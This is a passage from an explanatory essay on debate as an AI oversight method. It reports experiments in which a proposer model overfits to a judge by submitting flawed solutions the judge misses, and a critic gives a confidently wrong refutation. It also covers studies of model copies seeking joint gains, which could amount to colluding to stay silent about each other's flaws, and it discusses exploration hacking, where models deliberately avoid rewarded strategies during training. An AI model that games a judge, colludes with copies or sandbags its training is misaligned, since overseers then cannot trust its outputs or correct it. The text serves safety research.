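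Ten of the questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, chosen because Sonnet solved each in more than 5 per cent but no more than 60 per cent of its attempts. Without a critic, increasing *n* from 1 to 20 led the judge to approve more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. The proposer was overfitting to the judge by finding solutions with mistakes the judge missed. Adding a critic removed this effect, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further.

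Also optimising the critic or the rebuttal produced only small, statistically insignificant gains in accuracy. An ordinary critic that followed its prompt did about as well as one that chose the best of ten critiques. A stronger critic always lowers the proposer's payoff, but it changes accuracy only if it lowers the scores of some solutions more than others, because otherwise the proposer picks the same one of the 50 solutions.

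Arcadia leaves open the possibility that optimising the critic helps. The estimates become noisier as the critic selects from fewer strong critiques, so the experiment can't detect small benefits. The questions may also have been too easy, or the proposer too weakly optimised to need a better critic. A follow-up comment on the post separates two effects of using more critiques. Most of the benefit came from averaging over many ordinary critiques, which gives a more reliable score. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals.

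The results varied between tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the judge was already a useful guide there. On formal mathematical proofs, a rebuttal reduced accuracy. Giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate on the proofs but worse on the other two tasks.

In one published transcript, the judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. A proposer used a made-up formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For the smallest such network, where the walk starts at a centre connected to two outer points, the formula gives 6, but the correct number is 5. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the chance that the solution was correct at 59 per cent. A stronger critique wrongly gave 4 as the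 correct number, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The correct number is 5, because the walk reaches one outer point in one step and needs four more on average to reach the other. The formula is wrong, but so is the critic's refutation, which Arcadia classes as a successful counterexample. An honest equilibrium can contain false arguments like this one, as long as its answers are true. But a critic could use the same kind of confident miscalculation against a correct solution, especially since its instructions forbid it to concede even when the solution is right.

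Best-of-*n* also optimises each question separately, so unlike training, it can't produce a trick that fools the judge on every question. Arcadia considers a positive result with best-of-*n* necessary but not sufficient for training to work. Its researchers also turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money. As a result, critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the real one.

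### Do copies of a model take joint gains?

If a developer's extra penalties or rewards let both debaters gain together, a pact of silence may become an equilibrium. Two studies from 2026 suggest how readily language models find such gains when playing against copies of themselves. Both studies described a small game in a prompt and recorded the models' choices, without training the models on the payoffs.

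Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play against copies of themselves in games with two to ten options per player. The copies knew they were playing against the same model, but they played only once and couldn't communicate. Each copy was told to maximise its own reward and gave a probability for every option. The researchers also rotated the options' labels so that a habit of choosing the first one wouldn't look like coordination.

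The players' combined payoff was scored on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium, and +1 is the best possible outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Scores varied widely among the 11 open-weight models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

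A positive score doesn't always mean that the players passed up a higher payoff. In the earlier coordination game, where matching on left pays each player 2 and matching on right pays 1, the worst symmetric equilibrium is the random one, which pays 2/3 each. Two players who both choose right would score 0.25 and two who both choose left would score 1, though both pairs are playing an equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a clearer test, because a player who cooperates could always have earned more by defecting. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in that game. If mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0, a score of 0.5 corresponds to each copy cooperating about 38 per cent of the time.

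The copies did worse when they had to choose different options. Three of the open-weight models scored below −0.5 in such games, probably because copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice. Most models also scored below the equilibrium in team games with four to six players and three options each, although Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two strongest models on these because of the cost. The zero-sum games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, were only controls because they have no joint gain to score.

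Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested four models over 50 rounds of the same game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the three larger models cooperated in every round when asked for an immediate choice, while the smallest almost always defected. The researchers then replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", and tried 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, including six social dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

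| Model | Cooperation with the usual words | Cooperation with neutral labels | Cooperation in six random dilemmas | Random games played close to an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 72% | 0–95% | 8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 52% | 7–39% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 36% | 4–11% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 47% | 0–1% | 42% |

The words therefore affected the larger models' cooperation much more than the payoffs did. Removing a hint about the equilibrium or rescaling the payoffs had little effect on them. Asking the models to reason step by step often weakened their cooperation, and Llama-3-70B then defected almost every time. Cooperation also collapsed whenever one of the larger models played against Llama-3-8B, because the larger model responded to defection by defecting.

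Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the cooperation to a pattern in the models' internal activations that the words trigger. In Llama-3-8B, they raised the probability of cooperating from 0 to 92.5 per cent by adjusting the activations along one direction in a single layer. Their evidence for the larger models is weaker. They claim that the strength of the cooperative signal in a model's final layer matches its behaviour when it reasons step by step, but they count Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative even though its distance from equilibrium is 0.00, which by their own measure means that it always defects.

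In matching pennies, the zero-sum game tested, the larger models chose heads and tails about equally often, as the equilibrium requires, but mostly by alternating. If both players alternate in step, the coins match every time and the first player wins every round, even though each player chooses heads and tails equally often. When different large models played each other, the first player finished as much as 64 points ahead over 50 rounds. A developer who checks only how often a debater uses each kind of argument could miss the same weakness.

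These studies suggest that copies of a model may start out inclined to seek joint gains, depending on how the prompt describes the game. A debate prompt framed around opponents and winning could have the opposite effect from one framed around cooperation. The debaters' inclination at the start of training can't change the equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game, but if both can gain by staying silent about each other's flaws, it may determine whether they learn to expose those flaws or ignore them.

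### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI research agent that an AI company trains through debate and uses internally. The company would have to show that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, that the agent rarely makes mistakes in any such equilibrium, that its error rate stays low during use because training continues, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Here, equilibrium means neither debater could raise its average payoff across all debates by switching to a different model.

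To show that training has reached an equilibrium, the company would need to support three claims.

1. Some pair of models with realistic computing power plays an approximate equilibrium. This needs a proof, such as the one for prover-estimator debate, and none of the experiments bear on it.
2. Training has settled, so that neither debater gains from small changes. Buhl and colleagues would accept evidence that further training brings diminishing returns and that the debates look reasonable.
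3. The debaters couldn't do much better with a very different strategy either.

Guan and Hou's experiment shows why the second claim needs both kinds of evidence. Their prover's reward never improved. A developer who looked only at the flat reward curve might conclude that training had finished, but the incoherent subclaims show that it hadn't.

The third claim requires that training can find the equilibrium in a realistic amount of time. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence for this, namely that computers can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table. Guan and Hou's results suggest that a few dozen updates of a small model are not enough, but don't show how many would be. Models might also deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues think this is the most likely way for training to reach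 the wrong outcome, though they call that mostly a hunch. They also say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

One check they suggest is best-of-*n* sampling from a trusted model, to estimate how much reward a debater is missing. In Arcadia's experiment, choosing the best of many solutions raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, which is unsurprising because nobody had trained the model on the game. If a developer still saw such a gain after training, the slack in the equilibrium would be at least 0.4, with payoffs of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, though a small gain would be less informative.

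Buhl and colleagues also suggest freezing Alice, the prover, and continuing to train Bob, the estimator. If her reward doesn't fall much, they would take that as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. In a zero-sum game, however, this test measures how much more reward Bob could have gained. To measure this for Alice, a developer also has to freeze Bob and train her. An approximate equilibrium requires both gains to be small, and Guan and Hou did not measure either one.

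The matrix games are relevant to this safety case if the developer's added rewards or penalties let both debaters gain at once. In that case, showing that training has reached an equilibrium does not establish which one. The claim that the agent rarely makes mistakes would have to hold in every equilibrium, including any in which two copies of a model have learned not to point out each other's flaws.
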